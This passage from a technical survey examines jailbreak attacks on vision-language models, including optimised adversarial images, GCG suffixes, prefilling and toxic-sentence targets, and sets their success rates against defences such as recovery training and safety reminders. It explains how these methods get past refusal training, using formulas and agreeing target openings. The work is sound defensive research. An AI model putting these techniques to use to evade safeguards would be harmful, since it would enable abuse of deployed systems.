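so ten points is about 2.1 standard errors. A 95% interval runs from roughly 1 to 19 points. This is weak evidence of an advantage, and it gets weaker because 92% is the best result among several image budgets, although the GCG figure is also the best of several runs.

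Comparing the attacks request by request could be more precise, because both used the same kind of test set. If both were tested on the same 100 requests, the difference would be about 3.2 standard errors if the image failed only on requests where GCG also failed, and about 2.0 if the two never failed on the same request. The totals alone are not enough to tell which figure is closer.

The comparison may also have been uneven. Bailey and colleagues allowed GCG 32 tokens, the number they say LLaVA uses for an image. That looks too low. LLaVA's encoder, CLIP ViT-L/14, divides an image into patches 14 pixels wide, which makes 256 patches for a 224-by-224 image, and the connector passes on a vector for each. If so, the image attack had at least eight times as many positions to work with. But GCG could choose any tokens, while the images had to stay close to a photograph. With no limit on the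 image, the text attack scored 18 points higher.

The results for the other two attacks are much clearer. GCG produced the fixed sentence 13.5% of the time and never produced the leaked message, while images with a budget of 16/255 succeeded 99% and 90% of the time. Part of the gap comes from the strict scoring rule, since GCG often produced the fixed sentence followed by a few stray tokens. Still, the pattern matches the earlier result on Vicuna, where AutoPrompt rarely produced an exact string but nearly always obtained a real attempt at the request. Images had a large advantage when the attacker needed exact wording, but a jailbreak needs only a suitable opening, which text search could already produce.

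### Why an opening can decide the rest

Carlini and colleagues had found that a model tends to continue a response the way it began. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* offers an explanation, with measurements on a Gemma model and on Llama-2-7B-Chat, a smaller relative of the backbone that Bailey and colleagues attacked.

Llama-2-7B-Chat began its replies to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but only 2.1% when the researchers started its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot". It had learned from ordinary text that people who begin this way don't usually go on to help. Safety training can therefore achieve good results by making a refusal phrase likely and changing little else.

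To see whether it had done so, the researchers took harmful answers written by a jailbroken GPT-3.5 and fed them to the base and safety-trained models one token at a time. At each position they computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σᵥ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)]

where p(v) and q(v) are the probabilities that the safety-trained model and the base model give to token v as the next token. D is zero if the two models agree completely. It was much smaller after the first few tokens, so once a harmful answer was under way, the safety-trained model predicted its continuation much as the base model did.

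An extreme case shows why ordinary tests wouldn't reveal the problem. Let h be a harmful answer, h₁ its first token and h₂… the rest. Then

p(h | request) = p(h₁ | request) × p(h₂… | request, h₁)

If training drives the first factor to zero, the model never gives the harmful answer, even if the second factor is 1. An attack that restores the first factor doesn't have to do anything else. An image optimised for an agreeing opening does nearly this, but its vectors stay in the input while the model writes every later token, so they can also help or hinder the answer that follows.

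Ordinary training gives a model little reason to learn to refuse after it has begun a harmful answer. People who write example replies don't begin a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, the reward depends on replies the model produces. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so it gets almost no practice at recovering from one.

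The researchers tested this by prefilling, which means writing the first tokens of the reply for the model. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave a harmful reply 42.1% of the time when they prefilled five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% of the time when they prefilled 40. A refusal that depends on the opening can also fail by chance. Nguyen and colleagues asked Llama-2-7B-Chat each of 50 unaltered AdvBench requests 100 times, at a common setting for random sampling. For half of the requests, their language-model judge counted at least one reply as a jailbreak, though some of these replies were incoherent.

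### Teaching a model to change course

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* proposes fixing this by training on the missing examples. Each one consists of a harmful request, the first k tokens of a harmful answer and then a refusal. A harmless equivalent would read "Step 1: Mix the flour I cannot fulfil your request", which neither a person nor a model would normally write. In half of the examples k is zero, which is ordinary refusal training, and in the rest it is a random number from 1 to 100. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 such examples. They also included harmless requests paired with the model's own earlier answers, to preserve its usual behaviour elsewhere.

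| Attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, the same 330 requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |

After retraining, a judge preferred the model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model only slightly less often on ordinary instructions (49.5%, down from 51.8%). Retraining helped most against prefilling, which is almost exactly what the new examples train the model to resist. GCG, which searches for new input to use against the retrained model, still succeeded about one time in five. So the shallowness of safety training explains a good part of the attack's success, but probably not all of it.

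More recent models have the same weakness, though to different degrees. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found that starting the reply with 25 tokens of a harmful answer cut refusals on AdvBench from nearly 100% to below 10% in several models, including OpenAI's open model gpt-oss. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate fell more slowly, but was below 25% after 100 tokens. Models trained on recovery examples could still refuse further into a harmful reply. After 500 harmful tokens, a Gemma 2 model trained this way still refused about half of the requests, while the ordinary version refused almost none.

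The same paper suggests that the harmful opening changed what the models wrote next without erasing the information they needed to refuse. Chat models usually refuse directly after the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so Zhang and colleagues inserted it again partway through a harmful reply. Claude Sonnet 4 then refused more than 95% of the time, even after 500 harmful tokens. A simple classifier using the open models' internal state at the marker also distinguished harmful replies from harmless ones with over 99.5% accuracy.

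### Refusals that come too late

Vision-language models sometimes start refusing on their own, but only after they have given the harmful answer. Tang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Reminder*, call this delayed safety awareness. They recorded where signs of refusal appeared in the replies of LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL to two sets of harmful image-and-text requests. When they let the models write longer replies, the refusals clustered nearer the end. Some of these refusals may be little more than a closing warning. The requests also used legible text and ordinary pictures, not optimised images. Still, the finding suggested that a well-timed reminder could make the models refuse sooner.

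Their reminder is a soft prompt, a short run of trained vectors that need not correspond to words. They placed four vectors after a partial harmful answer and adjusted them until the model's next words were a refusal. They also placed the vectors inside harmless answers and trained them so that the model would continue those answers. During a conversation, a small classifier checks the model's internal state every 16 tokens. If it puts the probability of harm above 0.9, the system inserts the reminder.

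Tang and colleagues tested this on images optimised with Qi and colleagues' method, averaging over budgets of 32/255, 64/255 and 128/255.

| Model | No defence | Soft prompt at the start | Reminder during the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94.2% | 61.8% | 3.6% |
| MiniGPT-v2-7B | 91.7% | 22.3% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 95.4% | 53.0% | 7.9% |

The most informative comparison is the middle column, which shows results for a soft prompt trained on the same data but placed before the request. It worked nearly perfectly on ordinary harmful requests, but against optimised images it was much weaker than a reminder inserted during the reply. Timing is a plausible reason, since an image that makes agreement likely can override an instruction at the start but has less effect when the model is made to reconsider later. But the reminder also came with a classifier, so timing isn't the only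 difference between the two.

The classifier raised many false alarms. In a test with 400 harmless and 400 harmful prompts, the LLaVA version caught 98.5% of the harmful ones, but its reported precision implies that it also flagged about 55 of the harmless ones. Most of these false alarms need not lead to a refusal, because the reminder lets harmless answers continue. On a separate benchmark of ordinary image questions, LLaVA's refusal rate rose only from 0.5% to 1.8%. Qwen2-VL was affected more, and its score fell from 59.0 to 55.8. The tests didn't include images optimised to evade the classifier, which an attacker who knew about it would try to make.

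### Models that reason before they answer

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they reply, so "Sure, here is" is no longer the first thing they write. This makes it harder for an attacker to target the start of the reply, because teacher forcing needs every token between the request and the target, and nobody knows in advance which tokens the reasoning will contain. The attacker could instead target the opening of the reasoning, if that opening determines whether the model complies.

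*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) studied four open models by generating several chains of thought for each request and several replies for each chain. Replies varied much less once the chain was fixed, so a good part of the decision to refuse takes place during the reasoning. For requests where different chains led to opposite outcomes, the first sentence was often decisive in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which learned to reason by imitating a larger model. For one harmful request, a chain that began "I'm trying to figure out how someone might" led to compliance, with an average score of 0.98 out of 1 over 15 attempts, while one that began "someone is asking me how to" scored 0.00.

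The decision formed more gradually in GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI had trained to reason about its safety rules. Yin, Leong and colleagues (*Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, 2025) found a different weak point in other open models. They trained a classifier to predict from a model's internal state whether it would refuse. In poorly aligned reasoning models, the predicted chance of refusal rose during the reasoning and stayed high, then dropped sharply over the last few tokens before the reply. Better-aligned models, such as Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop. A chain of thought therefore gives a model more chances to refuse, but whether it uses them depends on its training.

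Reasoning training can also make a vision-language model easier to jailbreak. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps*, compared Qwen2.5-VL with R1-Onevision, a version trained further to reason. On Hades, a benchmark of image-based jailbreaks, the attack success rate rose from 19% to 69% with the extra training. Their defence uses a separate safety model to score each step of the reasoning. When a step scores badly, the defence adds the words "Wait, think safely" and has the reasoning model rewrite the step. This lowered the rate to under 6%, and accuracy on a mathematics benchmark barely changed. "Wait, think again" didn't work, so the mention of safety mattered.

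Intervening in only the first one to three reasoning steps was usually enough. Ghosal and colleagues picked the phrase using examples from the same four benchmarks they tested it on, so it may work less well against unfamiliar attacks. But the early reasoning steps seem to have much the same influence in these models as the opening words had in LLaVA, which makes them a natural target for an optimised image and a good place for a defence.

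## One image for many requests: Niu and colleagues, 2024

An attacker who needs a new image for every request has to run the optimisation each time. Bailey and colleagues had already avoided this by training an image on some AdvBench requests and using it on others. In 2024, Zhenxing Niu's group compared images made for many requests with images made for one. They also tried the harder task of finding a single set of pixel changes that would work when added to many different photographs.

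### Adding up the requests

Let q₁ … q_M be a set of requests and a₁ … a_M their agreeing openings. The group looked for the image X that maximises

Σᵢ log p(aᵢ | X, qᵢ)

This is the same as minimising the sum of the teacher-forced losses. With M = 1, it is an attack on a single request.

Each step moves the pixels along the sum of M gradients. A target token contributes less to this sum as its probability nears 1, so the requests that the model still refuses largely determine the step's direction.

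Summing over requests also favours changes that help with every request. If each gradient has a part shared by all requests and a part specific to its own, the shared parts add up in full, while the specific parts point in different directions and partly cancel. If the specific parts are independent, averaging over 25 requests cuts their typical size to a fifth.

The requests plausibly have much in common, because the refusals and the target responses both open with stock phrases, and the model can copy the rest of each target from the user's text. An image that makes the model agree and then copy should therefore work on new requests too. Overfitting was still a real possibility, because a 224-by-224 colour image has about 150,000 adjustable values, or about 6,000 for each of the 25 training requests.

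### A free image

Niu's group first optimised an image that did not have to resemble any photograph and could start as plain grey. They followed the test design of Zou and colleagues, with 25 requests for training and 100 others for testing. Both models they attacked use LLaMA-2 as the backbone.

| Model | Image made for one request | Shared image, 25 training requests | Shared image, 100 held-out requests |
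|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 77.5% | 88% | 92% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 77% | 92% | 92% |

The shared image did as well on new requests as on those used to make it. The group pointed out that MiniGPT-4's success rate was even higher on the new requests (92%) than on the training requests (88%), but that gap means little, because one more success among the 25 training requests would have closed it.

With 100 held-out requests, a rate of 92% has a 95% confidence interval of about 85% to 96%. This interval accounts for variation in the requests but not in the image, and another optimisation run might have produced a more or less effective image. Chance also affects the replies, because a model can answer the same input differently each time. *Utilizing Jailbreak Probability to Attack and Safeguard Multimodal LLMs* (2025) argues that an input therefore has a probability of jailbreaking a model.

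The near-copies in AdvBench could have made the held-out test too easy. *Efficient LLM-Jailbreaking by Introducing Visual Modality*, a follow-up by the same group (Niu, Sun and colleagues, 2024), is more convincing. They sorted AdvBench into nine categories and trained each image on 15 requests from one category. Images optimised from a randomly chosen picture succeeded on 72% of held-out requests from their own category and 73% from the other eight. Near-copies of the training requests can't explain the success in other categories, although AdvBench requests on different topics still resemble each other in form.

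Other groups have found universal images on many more models. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, optimised images against 30 models one at a time and succeeded on every one. Some of their target outputs were complete harmful answers, so an image can be universal without being optimised for an agreeing opening. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* reports a shared image, optimised on 50 requests from a different dataset, for the newer model Qwen2-VL. Without an attack, Qwen2-VL complied with 0.4% of AdvBench requests. The text part of the attack raised this to 10%, and adding the image raised it to 73%.

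### Why 25 requests did better than one

Niu's group concluded that harmful requests are closely related, so attacking them together works better than attacking them one at a time. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) supports the claim that the requests are related. Its experiments used GCG to make 1,200 suffixes for a small Gemma 2 model and tested them on 741 requests. Although each suffix was optimised for a single AdvBench request, most worked on at least 2% of the 741, or about 15.

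A relationship between requests explains why a shared image works on new ones, but not why it would beat an image made specially for one request. Any image that works for 25 requests also works for each of them, so at least as many images work for a single request as for all 25. The shared image itself worked for about 92% of the held-out requests. The 77% figure therefore more likely reflects a weakness in the single-request search, or in its target, than a lack of images that work.

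An image optimised for one request may overfit to the agreeing line, as Bailey and colleagues suspected, because it can exploit any quirk that makes that particular sentence likely. Fewer such quirks will help when the targets are 25 different sentences. The extra requests may also keep the search from getting stuck.

Text attacks show that the advantage of joint optimisation depends on the search method. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, Zou and colleagues found that GCG succeeded on 56% of requests when it optimised a separate text for each, and on 84% of held-out requests when it optimised one text for many. AutoPrompt's success rate on the same model fell from 45% with separate texts to 35% with a shared one. If joint optimisation were better simply because harmful requests are related, AutoPrompt should have benefited too. On Vicuna, GCG had almost no room to improve, since it already succeeded on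 99% of requests with separate texts.

### One perturbation for many photographs

In the second task, the group looked for a limited set of pixel changes, δ, that would work when added to any photograph in a category. The objective now sums over photographs as well as requests:

Σᵢ Σⱼ log p(aᵢ | Xⱼ + δ, qᵢ)

where Xⱼ is the j-th photograph. This is harder because the encoder isn't linear. To a first approximation, adding δ changes the loss by the product of δ and the gradient at that photograph, and the gradient differs from one photograph to the next. A change that helps on a picture of a car may do nothing on a picture of a street.

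For each of eight categories, the group trained on 25 requests and 10 photographs (250 pairs), then tested on 5 other requests and 10 photographs.

| Category | MiniGPT-4, training | MiniGPT-4, held-out | MiniGPT-v2, training | MiniGPT-v2, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosives | 73.6% | 38% | 17.6% | 12% |
| Drugs | 25.6% | 4% | 34.0% | 14% |
| Self-harm | 9.2% | 0% | 7.6% | 8% |
| Cybersecurity | 32.0% | 6% | 8.4% | 8% |
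| Physical assault | 46.4% | 18% | 64.0% | 12% |
| Terrorism | 4.8% | 4% | 43.6% | 6% |
| Economic crime | 30.4% | 18% | 61.6% | 20% |
| Firearms | 39.6% | 4% | 62.4% | 38% |

The perturbations had an average success rate of 33% on MiniGPT-4 and 37% on MiniGPT-v2 for the pairs used to make them, so they often failed even on these. On held-out pairs, the averages fell by more than half, to 12% and 15%, whereas the free image had shown no such drop.

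The differences between categories are much less certain. Each held-out rate comes from 50 pairs but only five requests, so a single request that always worked would add 20 points. Explosives had the highest rate on MiniGPT-4 and firearms on MiniGPT-v2, roughly as one would expect if the rates depended mostly on a few easy requests.

At these rates, a ready-made perturbation is of limited use to an attacker who wants to add it to any picture. Disguised images in general remain a threat, because an attacker can usually choose a photograph and optimise for that one alone. Bailey and colleagues did this with a photograph of the Eiffel Tower and reached 92% with changes of at most 8 brightness steps. Each additional photograph would need its own optimisation, but each resulting image could still work for many requests.

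Bailey and colleagues also found that it is hard to make an attack tolerate changes in the picture. When a square patch was in a known position, they could force their fixed sentence 95% of the time by controlling 7% of the pixels. When the patch could appear anywhere, they needed 51% of the pixels to reach 98%, and a patch covering about 29% of them never worked.

### Likelihood and success

All of these attacks are based on the assumption that a jailbreak is more likely to succeed when the model is more likely to begin its reply by agreeing. Liao and Sun showed that the lowest loss is a poor guide to which text will work, but they still found that texts with a lower loss were more likely to work.

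Bailey and colleagues' result, in which removing the limit on the image lowered success from 92% to 64%, seems to contradict the assumption. The two findings fit together if the chance of success through an agreeing opening is written as a product:

p(success) = p(opening) × p(real answer | opening)

Early in an attack, the probability of the opening is close to zero, so raising it brings large gains in success. Once it nears its maximum of 1, success depends mainly on how often a real answer follows the opening. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an image gives the opening a probability of 0.90 and a real answer follows 95% of the time, so the attack succeeds with a probability of about 0.86. If further optimisation raises the first number to 0.99 but lowers the second to 65%, the loss improves but the probability of success falls to 0.64.

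In the Qwen2-VL experiments, an image optimised for exact wording succeeded on 58% of AdvBench requests. A loss that also rewarded words of similar meaning raised this to 73% under the same restrictions on the image. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* attributes the gain to a smoother loss, which is easier to search, rather than to fewer empty agreements.

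Niu's free images also had no limit, yet they succeeded 92% of the time. Niu and colleagues used different models, training runs and rules for counting successes than Bailey and colleagues did.

### What counted as a success

Niu's group counted refusals and irrelevant replies as failures, and divided successes into three types:

- Type I gives harmful content in direct response to the request.
- Type II is partly about the request and partly a description of a harmful picture.
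- Type III repeats or rephrases the request and adds little information.

A Type III reply could be the empty agreement that Bailey and colleagues counted as a failure. The 92% rates aren't broken down by type, so they could hide a drop like the one Bailey and colleagues saw. The breakdown mattered in one of Niu and colleagues' transfer tests, where the total rate on InstructBLIP was 24% but only 2% of replies were Type I.

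Type II poses a different problem for the shared perturbations, because the group added them to photographs that matched the category of the request. A model could therefore score a success by mostly describing the picture. This is less of a concern for the free image, which could start from plain grey.

Schaeffer and colleagues couldn't tell how Niu and colleagues had sorted replies into the three types. They describe the scoring as a check for stock refusal phrases, which would count nonsense as a success, whereas Niu and colleagues say they excluded irrelevant replies. They also object that Niu and colleagues gave no success rates for ordinary images. When they gave LLaVA the request from one published example without any image, the model wrote nearly the same reply.

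That objection weakens the transfer results more than it weakens the 92% figure. LLaVA's backbone in that example was easily led to comply, while Bailey and colleagues found that a model built on LLaMA-2 complied only 4% of the time when given an ordinary photograph. If MiniGPT-4's baseline were similar, the optimised image would account for most of the 92%. It is much less clear how many of those replies were useful answers.

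Nguyen and colleagues point out that the reported success rate includes both real successes and failures that the evaluator accepts by mistake. If an evaluator accepts every real success and half of the failures, a true rate of 84% becomes a reported rate of 92%.

In the follow-up, Niu and colleagues changed how they judged success because some replies had opened with "Sure, here is a" and then refused. They used LLaMA Guard 2, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. By this measure, the images succeeded on 72% to 80% of held-out requests in their own category, depending on the starting picture. The training sets were also smaller and narrower, so the new measure may account for only part of the drop from 92%.

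### From image vectors back to words

In its last experiment, the group tested whether the optimised image could be turned into text. For each vector that MiniGPT-4 computed from the image, the group looked up the nearest tokens in the vocabulary and picked one, which gave a string of mostly unrelated word fragments. They added the string to a request and gave both to LLaMA-2 without an image.

A single string made this way worked on 30% to 34% of held-out requests. Strings from two weaker search methods, GBDA and PEZ, never worked in the same comparison, so meaningless text alone doesn't explain the result. The rate rose to 86% with five strings to try on each request and to 93% with twenty.

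Most of the improvement comes from having more tries. If a string works 33.8% of the time and tries are independent, at least one of five should work with probability

1 − (1 − 0.338)⁵ ≈ 0.87

which is almost exactly what the group found. For twenty tries the same formula gives more than 99.9%, so the observed 93% suggests that a few requests resisted nearly every string. More tries also give a judge more chances to make a mistake. By the formula that Nguyen and colleagues give, a judge that wrongly accepts 1% of failures would credit about 18% of hopeless requests with a success after twenty tries. GCG's 84% came from a single text, so the comparison with 93% is not an even one.

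In the follow-up, Niu and colleagues needed 0.37 hours per category to find text by way of an image, compared with 11.2 hours to search for it directly with GCG. They also tried optimising the vectors without an image and converting those to words, but the resulting text worked on only about a third of held-out requests, compared with 85% for text that came from images. They think the encoder keeps the vectors close to real words because it was trained to match pictures with captions. Krojer and colleagues later found that image vectors match vocabulary entries poorly, which makes this doubtful as a general explanation but doesn't rule out some benefit.

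The converted text is most useful for showing that the weakness lies in the backbone, LLaMA-2. MiniGPT-4's developers had frozen the backbone, so the same model answered both the image and the text requests, and the text requests didn't use the encoder or connector. Optimising the image had found inputs that the backbone already handled badly, some of which had rough equivalents in text. A more robust encoder could make such inputs harder to reach through an image, but the backbone would remain just as vulnerable to the text.

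## Harmful text as the target: Qi and colleagues, 2023, and later variants

Qi and colleagues optimised for harmful text itself instead of an agreeing opening, which is only a proxy for a harmful answer, though the text they chose doesn't answer any request. They optimised one image to make MiniGPT-4 likely to write 66 derogatory sentences: 21 about a gender, 28 about a race and 17 about humanity in general. They got the sentences by asking the original LLaMA, which had no safety training, for vicious remarks and picking out the harmful ones by hand.

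With y₁ … y₆₆ for the sentences, the loss is

L(X) = − Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | X)

The loss measures how likely the model is to produce the harmful target sentences given only the image, with no request in the input and no "Sure" in the target. The optimised image still weakened MiniGPT-4's refusals on subjects that none of those sentences mentioned.

### An image as a tuned prompt

The idea came from prompt tuning, a cheap way to adapt a language model. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights until it produces the wanted text. Prompt tuning leaves the weights alone and trains a soft prompt, like the one that Tang and colleagues later used as a defence. With θ for the weights and P for the soft prompt's vectors, the two methods solve

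min over θ of − Σᵢ log p_θ(yᵢ)  and  min over P of − Σᵢ log p_θ(yᵢ | P)

A jailbreak image solves the second problem indirectly, through the vectors that MiniGPT-4 computes from it, which act as P. The attacker is limited to vectors that some image produces, and a perturbation budget limits the choice further.

Earlier research had found that prompt tuning can match fine-tuning and can work from a few examples. Qi and colleagues therefore treated their sentences as examples of a "jailbroken mode" and relied on the model to generalise from them. Such generalisation would explain why an image trained on insults helps with other requests, but the experiments don't show that it is the reason. An image could also weaken refusals just by giving the backbone inputs unlike any in its safety training. In that case the content of the sentences would matter less, and other targets might work about as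 well.

### The hand-judged study

For their main test, Qi and colleagues wrote 40 harmful requests in four categories, sampled 10 replies to each from the 13-billion-parameter MiniGPT-4 and judged the replies by hand. A reply counted as a success if it contained the requested harmful content.

| Input | Identity attacks | Disinformation | Violence and crime | Malice towards humanity | All 40 requests |
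|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image | 26.2% | 48.9% | 50.1% | 20.0% | 40% |
| Image, ε = 16/255 | 61.5% | 58.9% | 80.0% | 50.0% | 67% |
| Image, ε = 32/255 | 70.0% | 74.4% | 87.3% | 73.3% | 78% |
| Image, ε = 64/255 | 77.7% | 84.4% | 81.3% | 53.3% | 79% |
| Image, no limit | 78.5% | 91.1% | 84.0% | 63.3% | 82% |
| Optimised text | 58.5% | 68.9% | 24.0% | 26.7% | 46% |

The last column is a calculation from the others, whose percentages fit categories of 13, 9, 15 and 3 requests.

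With an ordinary photograph, MiniGPT-4 already complied about half the time in two of the categories, so the 91.1% for disinformation overstates the jailbreak image's effect. MiniGPT-4's backbone, Vicuna, had learned to refuse only by imitating ChatGPT conversations. Each rate also depends on very few requests. The last category has only three, so a single request could account for its fall from 73.3% to 53.3% between two budgets.

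The image generalised beyond the 66 sentences used to optimise it. Those sentences contained no disinformation and no instructions for crime, yet with no limit on how much the image could be changed, success rose by 42 percentage points for disinformation and 34 for crime, compared with 52 for identity attacks. The identity attacks also covered groups that the sentences never mentioned.

An automated test on 1,000 other requests showed a smaller change. OpenAI's moderation service flagged 9.4% of replies with an ordinary image and 23.2% with the unlimited jailbreak image. Flags for harassment rose by 10.5 points and flags for violence by 4.0. The group notes that filters like this miss a lot of harmful text, but the larger rise in harassment flags suggests that part of the effect was hostile language rather than help with the requests.

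The optimised text in the bottom row had the same target and took far more computation to find, but it raised overall success only from 40% to 46%. It halved the success rate for violence and crime. Perhaps text that makes a model abusive also steers it away from giving instructions, but that is a guess. The search method was AutoPrompt, which GCG soon surpassed.

Qi and colleagues also attacked a model with stronger safety training, LLaVA built on LLaMA-2-13B-Chat. They froze the backbone so that training on images couldn't weaken its refusals. They used a different test for this model, giving it 1,225 phrases from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset meant to draw out toxic continuations, and scoring its outputs automatically with Perspective API. The share of outputs with at least one of six toxic traits rose from 9.2% with an ordinary image to 52.3% with an optimised one at ε = 32/255. The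 safety training didn't stop the image from changing the model's behaviour, but a model that writes insults after a nasty phrase won't necessarily answer dangerous questions.

### The same sentences in later attacks

Researchers still use these sentences. In *Seeing No Evil*, Li, Ren and Zhu (2026) ran the attack as a baseline on Qwen-VL, an open model from 2023. The attack succeeded on 68.8% of AdvBench requests, as scored by an automated judge.

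Mia and Amini (2025), in *JaiLIP*, kept the sentences but replaced the hard cap on each pixel value with a penalty:

L(X) = (mean squared change in pixel values) + c × (loss on the sentences)

where c sets the balance between a faithful picture and an effective attack. They tested it on BLIP-2, another open model from 2023, with RealToxicityPrompts and Perspective API. Toxic outputs rose from 33.7% with an ordinary image to 69.2%, compared with 64.0% for the best image made under a fixed budget. On MiniGPT-4 the corresponding figures were 28.0%, 66.4% and 57.1%. Mia and Amini call their changes imperceptible, although by both of their similarity measures the picture strayed further from the original than one made with ε = 16/255.

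They also optimised an image for a different target, 130 answers about transport, and tested it on 150 transport questions. GPT-5 judged 30.0% of BLIP-2's replies harmful with an ordinary image and 75.3% with the optimised one. Because the targets resembled the answers that the attacker wanted, this image had to generalise less than one trained on insults.

The researchers' university publicised the work in June 2026. Zimmerman (2026), in *FIU researchers reveal how altered images can bypass AI safeguards*, says small models of the kind small businesses use are particularly susceptible. The experiments can't support that comparison because they covered only BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4, not any larger or newer model.

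### Is continuing toxic text the wrong task?

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) argue in *Benign-to-Toxic Jailbreaking* that using derogatory sentences as targets optimises an image for the wrong task. Under teacher forcing, 19 of the words in a 20-word insult are scored with earlier words of the same insult already in the context. The image is therefore optimised mostly to make the model continue an insult, whereas a jailbreak has to make the model answer a request it would otherwise refuse.

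They first checked how readily models continue toxic text without an attack. They gave LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP an ordinary image and started the replies with phrases of varying toxicity. The models almost never continued the mildest phrases in a harmful way, but they continued the most toxic ones harmfully about 20% of the time.

Their alternative pairs harmless context with harmful words:

L(X) = − Σₖ log p(tₖ | X, b₁ … bₖ₋₁)

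where the b's are the words of a harmless sentence and tₖ is an unrelated insult. After "Humans need", for example, the sentence would normally go on to "clean air", but the loss rewards an insult. The preceding words do nothing to make it likely, so the image has to. Too much of this training made InstructBLIP's replies degenerate into abuse. Kim and colleagues therefore used the new loss in only 10% to 20% of the optimisation steps and the 66 sentences in the rest.

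The table gives their results on AdvBench at ε = 32/255, with three different judges scoring the replies.

| Model | Judge | Ordinary image | 66 sentences only | Mixed with the new loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | Llama Guard 3 | 62.1% | 77.9% | 83.6% |
| InstructBLIP | GPT-4o | 14.3% | 48.3% | 76.4% |
| InstructBLIP | Perspective API | 1.2% | 4.8% | 43.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Llama Guard 3 | 16.9% | 25.5% | 58.6% |
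| LLaVA-1.5 | GPT-4o | 9.2% | 15.9% | 47.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Perspective API | 0.1% | 1.3% | 14.9% |

The mixture did better than the old target in every row. If the old target mainly teaches the model to continue text, its disadvantage should shrink when the prompts are already toxic. This happened on LLaVA-1.5, where the two images scored 63.8% and 64.2% on Perspective API with RealToxicityPrompts. On InstructBLIP, the mixture image stayed well ahead, at 75.0% against 51.6%.

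The 66 sentences alone raised InstructBLIP's rate on AdvBench from 14.3% to 48.3%, as judged by GPT-4o, so the group's stronger claim, that the old target can't turn a refusal into an answer, is overstated. Kim and colleagues also chose the proportions of their mixture using results on AdvBench and HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, which may slightly inflate the method's scores on both.

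The objection is weaker when the target is an agreeing opening, because most of the early loss then comes from the first token, which directly follows the request. Kim and colleagues tried optimising for agreement only with text, which they added to requests alongside their image. Training that text to produce agreement after harmless sentences, instead of using GCG's usual target, raised success on AdvBench by 5 points on one model and 8 on the other, but success on HarmBench barely changed.

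### Agreement followed by harmful text

Liu and Tang (2025), in *VisualDAN*, combined the two kinds of target. They paired each harmful request with a reply that starts with a randomly chosen phrase of agreement, such as "Of course, let's proceed with your request", and continues with harmful text. The attack is named after "Do Anything Now", a well-known handwritten jailbreak. Its loss is the same sum over requests that Niu and colleagues used, but the longer targets should discourage empty agreement, because an image that makes the model agree and then stop leaves the harmful text unlikely.

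Results on MiniGPT-v2 fit this expectation. The hand-judged success rate on Qi and colleagues' 40 requests rose with every increase in the perturbation budget, from 12.5% at ε = 16/255 to 65.0% at 64/255 and 92.5% with no limit. Bailey and colleagues saw a drop when they removed the limit, but none appeared here. The longer targets may not be the reason, though, since Niu and colleagues also reached 92% on MiniGPT-v2 without a limit, with only agreeing openings as targets.

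Liu and Tang compared their image with one optimised for the 66 sentences, using the 7-billion-parameter MiniGPT-4 and requests from 13 categories. The average success rate was 39.8% with no attack, 57.1% with the older target and 74.9% with theirs. The 18-point gap can't be attributed entirely to the agreeing openings, because the new image was also trained on requests paired with answers, while the old one was trained without any requests. In a separate test on MiniGPT-v2, images trained with the openings did better than images trained without them. This is more direct evidence that agreement helps, but the test covered only one model and 40 requests.

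Liu and Tang found that adding more toxic sentences to the training targets can make a model more abusive but less likely to comply with harmful requests. With 1,000 toxic sentences, Perspective API rated 38.5% of outputs toxic and GPT-4 judged 85% of the attacks successful. With 3,000, toxicity rose to 53.0% but success fell to 27.5%, because the model began producing abuse that had little to do with the request.

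One of the paper's other comparisons is unusable. Its seven scores for the basic attack on MiniGPT-v2 from Detoxify, a second toxicity scorer, are identical to those Qi and colleagues had published for their text attack on MiniGPT-4, probably because of a copying error.

### Optimising the chance of success

Xu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Jailbreak on Multimodal LLMs*, optimise without target text. They define an input's jailbreak probability as the share of replies to it that would be harmful with unlimited sampling, and they try to raise that probability directly. The optimisation can therefore lead to any harmful reply, whether or not it opens by agreeing to the request.

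Since sampled replies provide no gradient, Xu and colleagues built a substitute that does. They sampled 20 replies to each training request, had GPT-4 label them, and trained small neural networks to predict the harmful share from MiniGPT-4's internal state. The loss for the image is

L(X) = (predicted jailbreak probability − 1)²

and its gradient runs back through the predictors and the model to the pixels.

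Good predictions need many replies per request. The standard error of a probability estimated from n replies is √(P(1 − P)/n), where P is the true probability. At P = 0.5, that is 22 percentage points for 5 replies and 8 for 40. When the group estimated the same input's probability ten times from 5 replies each, the estimates ranged from 0% to 80%. Predictors trained on 5 replies per request led to images that succeeded 71.0% of the time, compared with 79.9% for 20 replies and 81.1% for 40.

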